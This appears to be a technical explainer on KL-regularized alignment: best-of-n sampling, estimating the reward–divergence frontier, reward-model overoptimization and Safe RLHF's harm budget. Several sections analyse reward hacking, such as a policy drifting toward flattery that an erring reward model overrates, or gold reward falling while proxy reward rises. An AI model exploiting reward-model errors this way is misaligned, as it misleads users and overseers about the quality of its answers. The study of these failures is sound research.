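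The formula can also overestimate the divergence for real models. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on four prompts chosen for illustration. On prompts whose answers varied little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above their better estimates once n reached about 20. The reward was the response's log probability under the reference model, so the best response was also the most likely one, which is the worst case for the formula. A reward for brevity gave similar results. The formula should be much more accurate when answers vary more, as with a request for a short story.

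### Estimating the true divergence

Where the formula fails, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimate based on the reference probability of the response that best-of-n actually returned. Call this probability ε. They treat the returned response as the top segment of the interval, with length ε, and everything below it as continuous:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + q·log(q/ε), with q = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

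The first term comes from the continuous part and the second from the top segment. d(ε) is close to the old formula when ε is much smaller than 1/n, and close to −log ε when ε is much larger than 1/n. For the coin, d(ε) is 0.179 nats at n = 2 and 0.499 at n = 4, both closer to the true values than the old formula's results.

If ε is the probability of the best possible response, d(ε) is provably an upper bound on the divergence. In practice that response is unknown, so one averages d(ε) over the responses that best-of-n returns. This average never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that it is also never below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved it.

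The estimate can also be noisy. In one constructed example there are 200 responses, and the best three have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, in order. The divergence levels off near 2.3 nats while the third-best response is usually returned, then climbs again as n approaches 1,000 and the second-best begins to appear. Near such a climb, an estimate from a single returned response depends heavily on which response it was.

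### A proof by data processing

Mroueh proved the upper bound in a different way that also shows when the formula is exact. He uses the data processing inequality: passing two random variables through the same function can't increase the divergence between them, and leaves it unchanged if the function is reversible.

Let E be an exponential random variable with mean 1. For some non-decreasing function T, T(E) has the same distribution as the reward of a reference response. Since T preserves order, applying it to the largest of n independent copies of E gives the reward of the best of n responses. The divergence between the best-of-n reward and the reward of a single reference response is therefore at most the divergence between the largest of the n copies and E, which a standard calculation shows is log n − (n − 1)/n.

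The remaining step is to convert the divergence over rewards into a divergence over responses. If every response has a different reward, the reward identifies the response, so the two divergences are equal. If some responses tie, Mroueh assumes that those sharing a reward appear in the same proportions under best-of-n as under the reference, which random tie-breaking guarantees. Beirami and colleagues assume finitely many responses and no ties, so Mroueh's version covers more cases.

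Equality holds when no two responses have the same reward and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, because T is then invertible. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its cumulative distribution rises in steps and the formula is always at least slightly too high.

The same argument bounds other measures of distance. For the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_n), it gives n − 1 − log n. At n = 64 this is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction. It is so large because best-of-64 almost never returns the responses that the reward model scores lowest, although the reference produces them regularly. Losing those responses adds little to a KL penalty in the usual direction.

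### Best-of-n against the best possible win rate

Could another policy win as often with less divergence? A response's chance of beating a draw from the reference is its position u on the interval, the share of reference responses that it outscores. As Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out, maximizing the win rate at a fixed divergence is therefore the familiar constrained problem with u in place of the reward. The solution is a tilt proportional to e^(cu), where c = 1/β. Under the same continuity assumption as before, its win rate W and divergence are

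W = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c·W − log((e^c − 1)/c)

At c = 4.80, the optimal policy has a win rate of 80% and a divergence of 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate at 0.636 nats, about 3% more. At 0.636 nats, the optimal policy would win 80.4% of the time. This difference in win rate at equal divergence is largest at n = 2, where the optimal policy wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. By n = 16, both round to 94.1%.

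The two policies agree because they weight responses near the top of the interval almost identically. Best-of-n weights a response by uⁿ⁻¹, which is approximately e^(−(n−1)(1−u)) near u = 1. Like the optimal weight, this approximation is exponential in u. The policies differ most at low u, where there is very little probability when n is large.

A nearly optimal win rate does not imply a nearly optimal average reward, because a win rate counts narrow and large wins equally. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03σ, while the tilt with the same divergence raises it by 1.13σ. At n = 1,000, the gains are 3.24σ and 3.44σ. With the exponential reward of mean 1, which has a fatter upper tail, best-of-4 gains 1.08 and the tilt gains 1.59. The tilt gains more from the rare responses with very high rewards.

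Which comparison matters depends on whether the sizes of the rewards are meaningful. Gui and colleagues favor the win rate because they think preference judgments reveal only the order of the rewards. They accept that the win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log odds that one is preferred to the other, so its size matters too.

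The two goals also lead to different patterns of divergence across prompts. When responses are varied, best-of-n and the policy with the best win rate each have the same divergence on every prompt. A tilt with one β for all prompts has more divergence where rewards vary more. If rewards are normal and have twice the standard deviation on one prompt as on another, the tilt's divergence is four times as large on the first prompt. Best-of-n can't vary its divergence this way unless n varies with the prompt.

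### Long responses

For very long responses, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the reward frontier as well, under two strong assumptions. The model must be memoryless, so that each of the m tokens is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the reward must be a sum of scores for the individual tokens. They set n = exp(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token, and compare best-of-n with the tilt whose total divergence is mδ. Their theorem states that

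KL(π_n‖π_β)/m → 0 as m → ∞

Roughly, e^(mδ) draws are enough to expect an event of probability about e^(−mδ). In a long memoryless sequence of m tokens, the probability that the average token score reaches a given level shrinks exponentially with m, at a rate equal to the per-token divergence of the tilt whose mean score is that level. So the best of e^(mδ) responses has about the same average score as the tilt with a divergence of δ nats per token. By the lemma about near-optimal policies, a policy within the budget that nearly matches the tilt's reward must also be near it in divergence.

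The theorem covers only the divergence per token, although the paper's introduction describes the divergence between the two policies as vanishingly small. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.01 nats per token would add up to 10 nats.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* drops the assumption of independent tokens and proves the same limit for Markov models, in which each token depends on the one before, with a reward that sums scores for neighboring pairs. A state can also contain several preceding tokens, so a language model with a finite context window formally qualifies. But the limit then describes responses much longer than the window, and most real responses fit inside it. The assumption of an additive reward is arguably harder to defend. It suits a penalty for repeated words, but a learned reward model scores the response as a whole, and one false sentence can ruin an otherwise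 good answer.

The same work shows exactly when best-of-n coincides with the tilt for a response treated as a single unit. With continuous, distinct rewards, the two coincide if and only if the reward has a maximum and its probability falls off exponentially below that maximum. Such a reward can be written as b + β(n − 1)·log u, where b is the maximum, so exp(r/β) is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, the best-of-n weight.

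This may explain why Yang, Salamatian and colleagues found that best-of-n was within 0.01 nats of the tilt for every n up to 1,000, a result they called striking. They used randomly generated models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and the rewards were the logarithms of random probabilities. If they generated those probabilities by normalizing uniform random numbers, a common method, the rewards had almost exactly the required exponential distribution, and the agreement is only weak evidence about learned rewards.

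Mroueh gives a bound for finite n, which would be more useful than a limit. For a reward between −M and M and n = e^Δ, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with budget Δ is at most

√(2π)·(M/β)·(e^(2M/β) − 1)·e^(−Δ/2)

This bound grows with n despite its last factor, because β has to fall as the budget rises. A tilt of a reward in this range can't have a divergence above 2M/β, so e^(2M/β) is at least n. The bound is therefore at least 0.61 nats at n = 2 and 2.6 nats at n = 4.

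### Paying in samples

Best-of-n keeps divergence low but requires a lot of computation. Inverting the formula gives n ≈ e^(Δ+1) for all but the smallest values of Δ, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. The 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for over 24 tokens would take about 8,100 samples per answer. At the same rate per token, a 100-token response would need about 800 trillion samples. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

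One can also express this divergence in terms of β. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, a tilt that approximates best-of-n, with β falling roughly as σ/√(2·log n), where σ is the spread of the rewards. Increasing n from 64 to 4,096 doubles log n, so β falls only by a factor of about 1.4.

Accepting more divergence can reduce the number of samples needed. Beirami and colleagues analyze rewind-and-repeat, a procedure that draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If the reference reaches the threshold with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, has a win rate of 1 − w/2, and diverges from the reference by −log w. For a win rate of 0.8, it takes 2.5 draws on average and diverges by 0.916 nats, whereas best-of-4 takes four draws and diverges by 0.636 nats. In the safety example, drawing until an answer is safe takes 1.11 draws on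 average and gives the smallest divergence of any perfectly safe policy, 0.105 nats.

The number of draws also gives an unbiased estimate of this procedure's divergence, without requiring any response probabilities. If the Mth draw is the first to reach the threshold, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M is 1. For example, a first success on the third draw gives an estimate of 1.5 nats.

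Training a model to imitate best-of-n also avoids drawing n samples for every answer, because most of the sampling happens once, before deployment. Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the winning responses alone brought only marginal improvement, so their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of each n samples. Relative to the reference, best-of-n raises the log odds of the best sample over the worst by an average of (n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 18.15 at n = 8, and they train the model toward that value. Because the trained model only approximates best-of-n, n no longer determines its divergence, which must be estimated from the model's own probabilities.

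## Estimating the frontier for a real model with a learned reward

We can tell whether a trained model has diverged more than its reward required only if we know the frontier. The frontier depends on how the reward is distributed under the reference policy, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the frontier from responses sampled from the reference policy and their rewards, so a developer can plot it before training the model.

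### Reweighting a pool of samples

For each prompt, draw n responses from the reference policy and score them. Then choose a β, give response i the weight exp(r_i/β), and divide by the total so that the weights w_i sum to 1. The tilt's expected reward is approximately Σ w_i·r_i, and subtracting the plain average of the rewards gives the gain. The divergence is approximately

Σ w_i·r_i/β − log[(1/n)·Σ exp(r_i/β)]

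which is the log ratio from the tilt's formula, averaged with the same weights. Averaging both quantities over prompts gives one point on the frontier. Other values of β give the rest of the curve, and they can all reuse the same samples.

Suppose the pool for one prompt has four responses, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. At β = 1 their weights are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The expected reward rises from 1.5 to 2.49, at a divergence of 0.44 nats. At β = 0.1 the best response has almost all the weight, so the gain is about 1.5 and the divergence is about log 4, or 1.39 nats. Lowering β further barely changes either estimate, even if the model could produce responses with rewards well above 3.

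Small values of β fail in the same way even with larger pools. In effect, the method replaces the reference policy with one that picks one of the n samples at random, and computes that policy's frontier exactly. The estimated divergence equals log n minus the entropy of the weights, so it cannot exceed log n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples. Estimating a point at D nats therefore requires at least e^D samples per prompt, and estimating it accurately requires more. If the reward is normally distributed, for example, a pool of 10,000 contains on average 0.3 responses with a reward at least as high as the optimal policy's mean reward at 8 nats.

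On average, the error also puts the estimated curve on or below the true one. The highest reward at a budget Δ is the minimum over β of βΔ + β·log Z, and the estimate of log Z is too low on average because it is the logarithm of a sample average.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimated gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly at small β. Curves from 10 or 100 samples were too low and stopped too early, while those from 1,000 and 10,000 nearly coincided over most of the range. They conclude that about 1,000 samples are enough, but a curve from 1,000 samples cannot extend past 6.91 nats.

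The weights computed from reward r can also be used to average any other score, which estimates what that score's average would be after the tilt toward r. A developer who had gold rewards for the sampled responses could use this to predict how optimizing the proxy would change the average gold reward.

### Three methods against the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and on answering prompts from BeaverTails, a collection designed to elicit harmful responses. The reference model was Pythia-1B, with one billion parameters, for the first task and Zephyr-7B, with seven billion, for the second. The reward models were the same size as the policies. The researchers estimated each frontier from 10,000 samples per prompt, with β between 0.01 and 10, and compared it with best-of-n and two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal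 policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update moves the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

The highest reward gains within the range of each estimated frontier were:

| | BeaverTails, up to 9.14 nats | TL;DR, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
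| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n was on or near the frontier at every n, and both reinforcement learning algorithms were well below it at every divergence. On BeaverTails, with 13 runs per algorithm, the best GRPO run reached 77% of the frontier's highest gain and the best PPO run reached 75%. On TL;DR, with 15 runs per algorithm, the best runs reached 73% and 55%. Gains depended heavily on the settings. PPO's gains on TL;DR ranged from 0.011 to 0.214, and the two highest came from runs too noisy for the main comparison.

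Best-of-n and the frontier agree at the far end of the curve partly because of how the frontier is estimated. The BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14 nats, almost at the 9.21-nat ceiling, where the estimate amounts to taking the highest reward in a pool of 10,000 samples, just as best-of-10,000 does. The agreement at moderate n is more informative, since best-of-4 would fall about 9% below the frontier if the reward were normally distributed. Using too few samples probably does not explain why PPO and GRPO fall below the frontier, because a larger pool would on average raise the frontier and widen the gap.

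### Necessary and excess divergence

A policy below the frontier has more divergence than its reward requires, and one can say exactly how much more. Let π be the trained policy and π_β the tilt with the same expected reward. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_β)

This holds because log(π_β/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z, which has the same average under both policies when their rewards are equal. The first term on the right is the smallest divergence at which any policy can earn that reward, and the second is the excess. In the example where the model is safe nine times in ten, a policy that always refuses diverges by 4.61 nats, of which 0.105 are necessary for perfect safety and 4.50 are excess.

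If the reward gain on the frontier grows with the square root of the divergence, a policy that achieves three-quarters of the frontier's gain at its divergence could have reached the same reward with about 56% of that divergence. The other 44% comes from the training method. So if a model loses some ability in training, its divergence is poor evidence that the loss was necessary to reach its reward. The excess divergence may be harmless, such as a stock opening sentence. Moving to the frontier also doesn't guarantee that abilities survive, because the necessary divergence can also damage them.

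A better training algorithm may not remove all of the excess, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues see a structural limitation of current methods and call for better algorithms. The frontier allows the ideal reweighting on every prompt separately, whereas a trained network has one set of parameters for all prompts and has to generalize to new ones. Best-of-n avoids this difficulty by scoring n candidates for the prompt it is answering. Some of the gap may therefore come from generating one response instead of n, and the experiment can't separate that from poor optimization.

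Measuring the divergence of a trained policy is also difficult. The usual method is to average the log ratio over responses drawn from that policy. This average is unbiased only if the responses come from the distribution whose probabilities enter the ratio. If the responses are sampled at a lower temperature, which favors likely tokens, but the probabilities are computed at the normal temperature, the result is not the divergence of either distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't specify how they measured the divergence of their PPO and GRPO checkpoints. Their PPO runs vary a setting T, presumably the temperature, between 0.3 and 1. For best-of-n they used the estimate of Beirami and colleagues, so the points they compare don't all come from the same estimator.

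The comparison covers two fairly small models in a single study. It agrees with an older finding that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n, but most of the policies in that earlier work were trained without a KL penalty, so their objective did not directly discourage divergence.

### When the gold reward falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mainly examines what happens to the gold reward when a policy optimizes a proxy. A frontier computed from a proxy limits only the proxy score, and gold reward can fall while that score rises.

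Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the large model's score as the gold reward.

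Gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain well:

best-of-n: a·d − b·d²

reinforcement learning: a·d − b·d·log d

Each method has its own constants a and b. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

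Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so gold reward declined later in optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, moving a policy closer to the proxy frontier does not improve its gold reward.

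Reinforcement learning also peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n, despite its much larger divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. For the same reason, the fact that PPO and GRPO fall below the proxy frontier doesn't show that people would prefer best-of-n's responses to theirs.

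*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model, also over-optimize. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence.

### How much divergence the data can support

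Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. After M comparisons, the gold gain of any policy within the budget Δ is at most

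σ·√(2·min{Δ, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit is the square-root bound. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others. The best possible result is therefore about as good as picking the largest of 2pM normal draws. Beyond roughly log(pM) nats, extra divergence brings no gain, and ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by only 2.3 nats.

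The independence assumption is severe, because a useful reward model generalizes to responses it has never seen, and the theory represents that ability only through p. The theory also predicts that the gold reward plateaus rather than falls, because its ideal proxy is the average gold reward given the data, and optimizing that proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. A shortage of data can therefore explain why the gains stop, but the decline that Gao and colleagues saw requires a proxy with systematic errors.

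Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n and the exponential tilt to these pools, without training any policies. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold gain followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, which is unsurprising because log M only doubles over this range.

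### How error enters the tilt

Write e(y) for the proxy reward of a response minus its gold reward. The tilt toward the proxy is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r_gold(y)/β)·exp(e(y)/β)

The learned reward's tilt is the gold reward's tilt multiplied by exp(error/β), the factor that Monteiro Paes and colleagues single out as the source of reward hacking. If the reward model overrates a response by 1, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is empty flattery, which the reward model scores 1 higher than everything else. The tilted model produces flattery 0.03% of the time at β = 1, 1.5% at β = 0.2 and 69% at β = 0.1.

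However, a large error doesn't always lower the gold reward. If the error is independent of the gold reward under the reference policy, tilting toward the proxy gives the same average gold reward as tilting toward the gold reward with the same β, and the error only adds divergence. When the two rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gold gain is ρσ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, so the gain keeps rising with divergence. If the error has the same variance as the gold reward, ρ is 0.71, and at any divergence the policy gets 71% of the gain that a perfect reward model would allow.

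Gao and colleagues used a similar argument to show that independent normal noise couldn't explain their results. They attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Comparisons can also miss large errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of labelers who compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 1 to the reward of every refusal would then leave the fit of the Bradley–Terry model unchanged, but at β = 0.1 it would multiply the odds of a refusal by about 22,000.

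A common remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss of gold reward from using a proxy then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, if their errors average to zero. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. Their bound also contains a constant that can reach e^(2/β)/β for rewards between −1 and 1. At β = 0.1 this is nearly 5 billion, although the loss itself can't exceed 2. And if users disagree, a single reward fitted to their pooled comparisons may represent none of them, however many models one averages.

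Mroueh approaches the fall through a bound that transfers from proxy to gold reward. With e now measured relative to its average under the reference, the policy tilted toward the proxy satisfies

gold gain ≤ proxy gain − β·log E[exp(e/β)]

where the expectation is under the tilt toward the gold reward. Mroueh then assumes that the subtracted term is at least δ times that tilt's divergence from the reference, for some positive δ. For a sub-Gaussian proxy, this gives a bound that is a square root of one divergence minus a multiple of another, much like the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues. But the assumption already says that overestimation grows with divergence, so it supplies most of the explanation. It also fails for independent normal error once β is small enough, because the subtracted term grows as 1/β while the divergence grows as 1/β².

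For best-of-n, Mroueh instead assumes that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε. His argument, applied in the other direction, implies that the gold gain is at most 2ε below the proxy gain.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A small divergence guarantees very little without a limit on the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward has heavy tails, some policy has both an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. A reward has heavy tails if the probability that it exceeds s shrinks more slowly than any exponential in s.

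Suppose a proxy reward exceeds s with probability 1/s³ for s above 1. A reward above 1,000 then has probability 10⁻⁹. A policy that raises this probability to 1% increases the average reward by at least about 10, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also increases the average by at least about 10, at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−s) instead, an exponential tail, both changes would require about 10 nats.

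If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy has gained nothing of value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the gold reward has a light tail, its gain must approach zero as the divergence does, even though the proxy reward can grow without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Exponential tilting can't prevent this, because Z is infinite at every β.

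The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They also prove that if the error and the gold reward are independent, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

The errors of actual reward models are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, since a limit on response length also limits rewards. But rewards could still look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach, and that is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found them broadly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. A policy that produced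 the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2-chat by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is some evidence against the catastrophic case for these models, but a light-tailed reward can still have the kinds of errors that made gold reward fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

One response is to replace the KL penalty with a divergence that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. The chi-squared divergence is

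χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]

In the heavy-tailed example, the first policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000 and the second about 100 million, even though the second has a smaller KL divergence.

Chi-squared divergence also limits how much reward error can matter. The proxy gain minus the gold gain equals the covariance, under the reference, between the error and the ratio π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the error times √χ². Mroueh shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so the possible loss grows as √n while the KL divergence grows only as log n. Suppose the proxy reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.1:

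| n | KL divergence in nats | Proxy gain | Most that error can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 7.07 |

The guaranteed gold gain is 0.92 at n = 4, 1.50 at n = 16 and 1.01 at n = 1,000. No gain is guaranteed at n = 10,000. These are worst cases, in which the error is concentrated on exactly the responses that best-of-n selects.

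Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build a theory on this idea. They measure how well the reference policy covers a better policy π* by the average of π*/π_ref under π*, which equals 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref). A small value means the reference already produces π*'s responses fairly often. They prove that best-of-n over-optimizes when n is too large. With a well-chosen n it can be optimal, but only under the stricter condition that π*/π_ref is bounded for every response, not just on average.

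Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty by rejection sampling, which accepts or discards candidate responses at random. Under this penalty, once a response's reward is above some threshold, its probability ratio rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so overrating a response does much less damage. Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible guarantee and that drawing more samples doesn't make it over-optimize. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

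No method can fully remove the effect of error. Huang and colleagues show that every algorithm has cases where its gold reward falls short of π*'s by at least a quarter of the root-mean-square error times the square root of the coverage value. With an error of 0.1 and a coverage value of 100, the shortfall in such a case is at least 0.25.

A chi-squared penalty also heavily penalizes making rare good responses more common. If a model answers a prompt safely only once in a thousand tries, making it always answer safely requires a KL divergence of 6.91 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999. The penalty is the same whether or not the reward model is right about the rare response.

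## Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness with a Lagrange multiplier

A single reward combines an answer's usefulness and harm into one number, which fixes the trade-off between them before training begins. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximizes the reward subject to a limit on the average cost. With a KL penalty, this problem also has an exact solution. The solution contains one new number, the harm multiplier λ, which is the rate at which the maximum KL-penalized reward falls as the limit tightens.

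### Separate scores for help and harm

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and to mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Workers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but on only 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

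The reward model is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the helpfulness rankings. The cost model fits the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with the more harmful answer as the winner. It also trains on the safe and unsafe labels, which push the cost c(x,y) above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. Comparisons determine only differences in cost or reward, so without the labels a limit on the cost would have no fixed meaning.

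Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted a cost of at most zero for every answer the model could give. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. With τ for the harm budget, the problem is to

maximize E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E_π[c] ≤ τ

where the averages run over prompts as well as responses. (Their formal statement omits the KL penalty, but their training included one.)

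### The optimal policy and its multiplier

Lagrange's method charges λ for each unit of average cost above the budget and refunds λ for each unit below it, with λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − λ·(E_π[c] − τ)

For a fixed λ, this is the ordinary penalized problem with r − λc in place of r, plus the constant λτ. The best policy is therefore the exponential tilt

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

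and the value of L at this policy is

g(λ) = β·E_x[log Z_λ(x)] + λ·τ

This function of one variable is called the dual. Its derivatives, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, are

g′(λ) = τ − E_{π_λ}[c] and g″(λ) = E_x[Var_{π_λ}(c)]/β

The dual's first derivative with respect to λ is the budget τ minus the expected cost. Its second derivative is never negative, so the dual is convex and increasing λ never increases the expected cost. If the policy with λ = 0 is already within the budget, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, the dual is lowest where the expected cost equals τ, and bisection can find that point.

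Minimizing the dual solves the original problem. If a policy's expected cost is at most τ, its penalty term is at most zero, so its objective is at most L, which is at most g(λ). Every value of the dual is therefore an upper bound on what any permitted policy can achieve. At the λ where the expected cost of π_λ is exactly τ, the penalty is zero and g(λ) equals the objective of π_λ, so no permitted policy can do better. This equality between the lowest value of the dual and the highest value of the original problem is called strong duality.

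The argument requires a finite λ of this kind. The usual guarantee that one exists is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below τ. As λ grows, the expected cost of π_λ falls toward the lowest cost among the responses the reference can produce. If that lowest cost is below τ and the scores are bounded, the expected cost must reach τ at some finite λ.

The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the best attainable value of E[r] − β·KL increases as the budget loosens. That increase can reflect a change in KL divergence as well as in helpfulness.

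### A prompt with three answers

Suppose the model can give three answers to a prompt, and β = 1:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reference | No harm limit | Cost at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.646 | 0.100 |
| Safe and useful | 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.604 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.117 | 0.296 |

The last three columns are probabilities. Without a harm limit, the optimal policy has an average reward, or helpfulness, of 1.53, an expected cost of 0.65 and a divergence of 0.30 nats. We search for the λ that lowers the expected cost to 0.1. The expected cost is 0.20 at λ = 2, 0.08 at λ = 3 and 0.03 at λ = 4, and it reaches 0.1 at λ ≈ 2.80. Helpfulness is then 0.80 and the divergence is 0.22 nats.

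The harm limit thus reduces helpfulness by 0.73 and divergence by 0.07 nats. If divergence measured this kind of alignment tax, the safer policy would appear to have a lower tax. Divergence falls because training for helpfulness alone more than doubles the probability of the harmful answer, and the limit prevents that increase.

The relationship reverses under tighter limits:

| Harm budget | λ | Helpfulness | Divergence in nats | Refusals |
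|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 1.53 | 0.30 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.15 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.08 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 5.20 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 33% |
| 0 | no finite value | 0.67 | 0.48 | 33% |

Helpfulness falls at every step, but the divergence first falls and then rises. The reference has a helpfulness of 0.90, so the policy is more helpful than the reference at a budget of 0.3 and less helpful at a budget of 0.1.

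The last row shows what happens when Slater's condition fails. Some policies never give the harmful answer, but no policy has an expected cost below zero. The tilt reaches zero cost only in the limit λ → ∞.

The multiplier, λ = 2.80, measures the change in regularized reward, which includes the divergence penalty as well as helpfulness. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the regularized reward by 0.027, close to 2.80 × 0.01. Helpfulness rises by only 0.013, and the rest of the increase comes from a smaller divergence penalty, because the policy moves back toward the reference's 30% rate of harmful answers. At this point, each additional unit of harmlessness reduces helpfulness by 1.33 units, less than half of λ.

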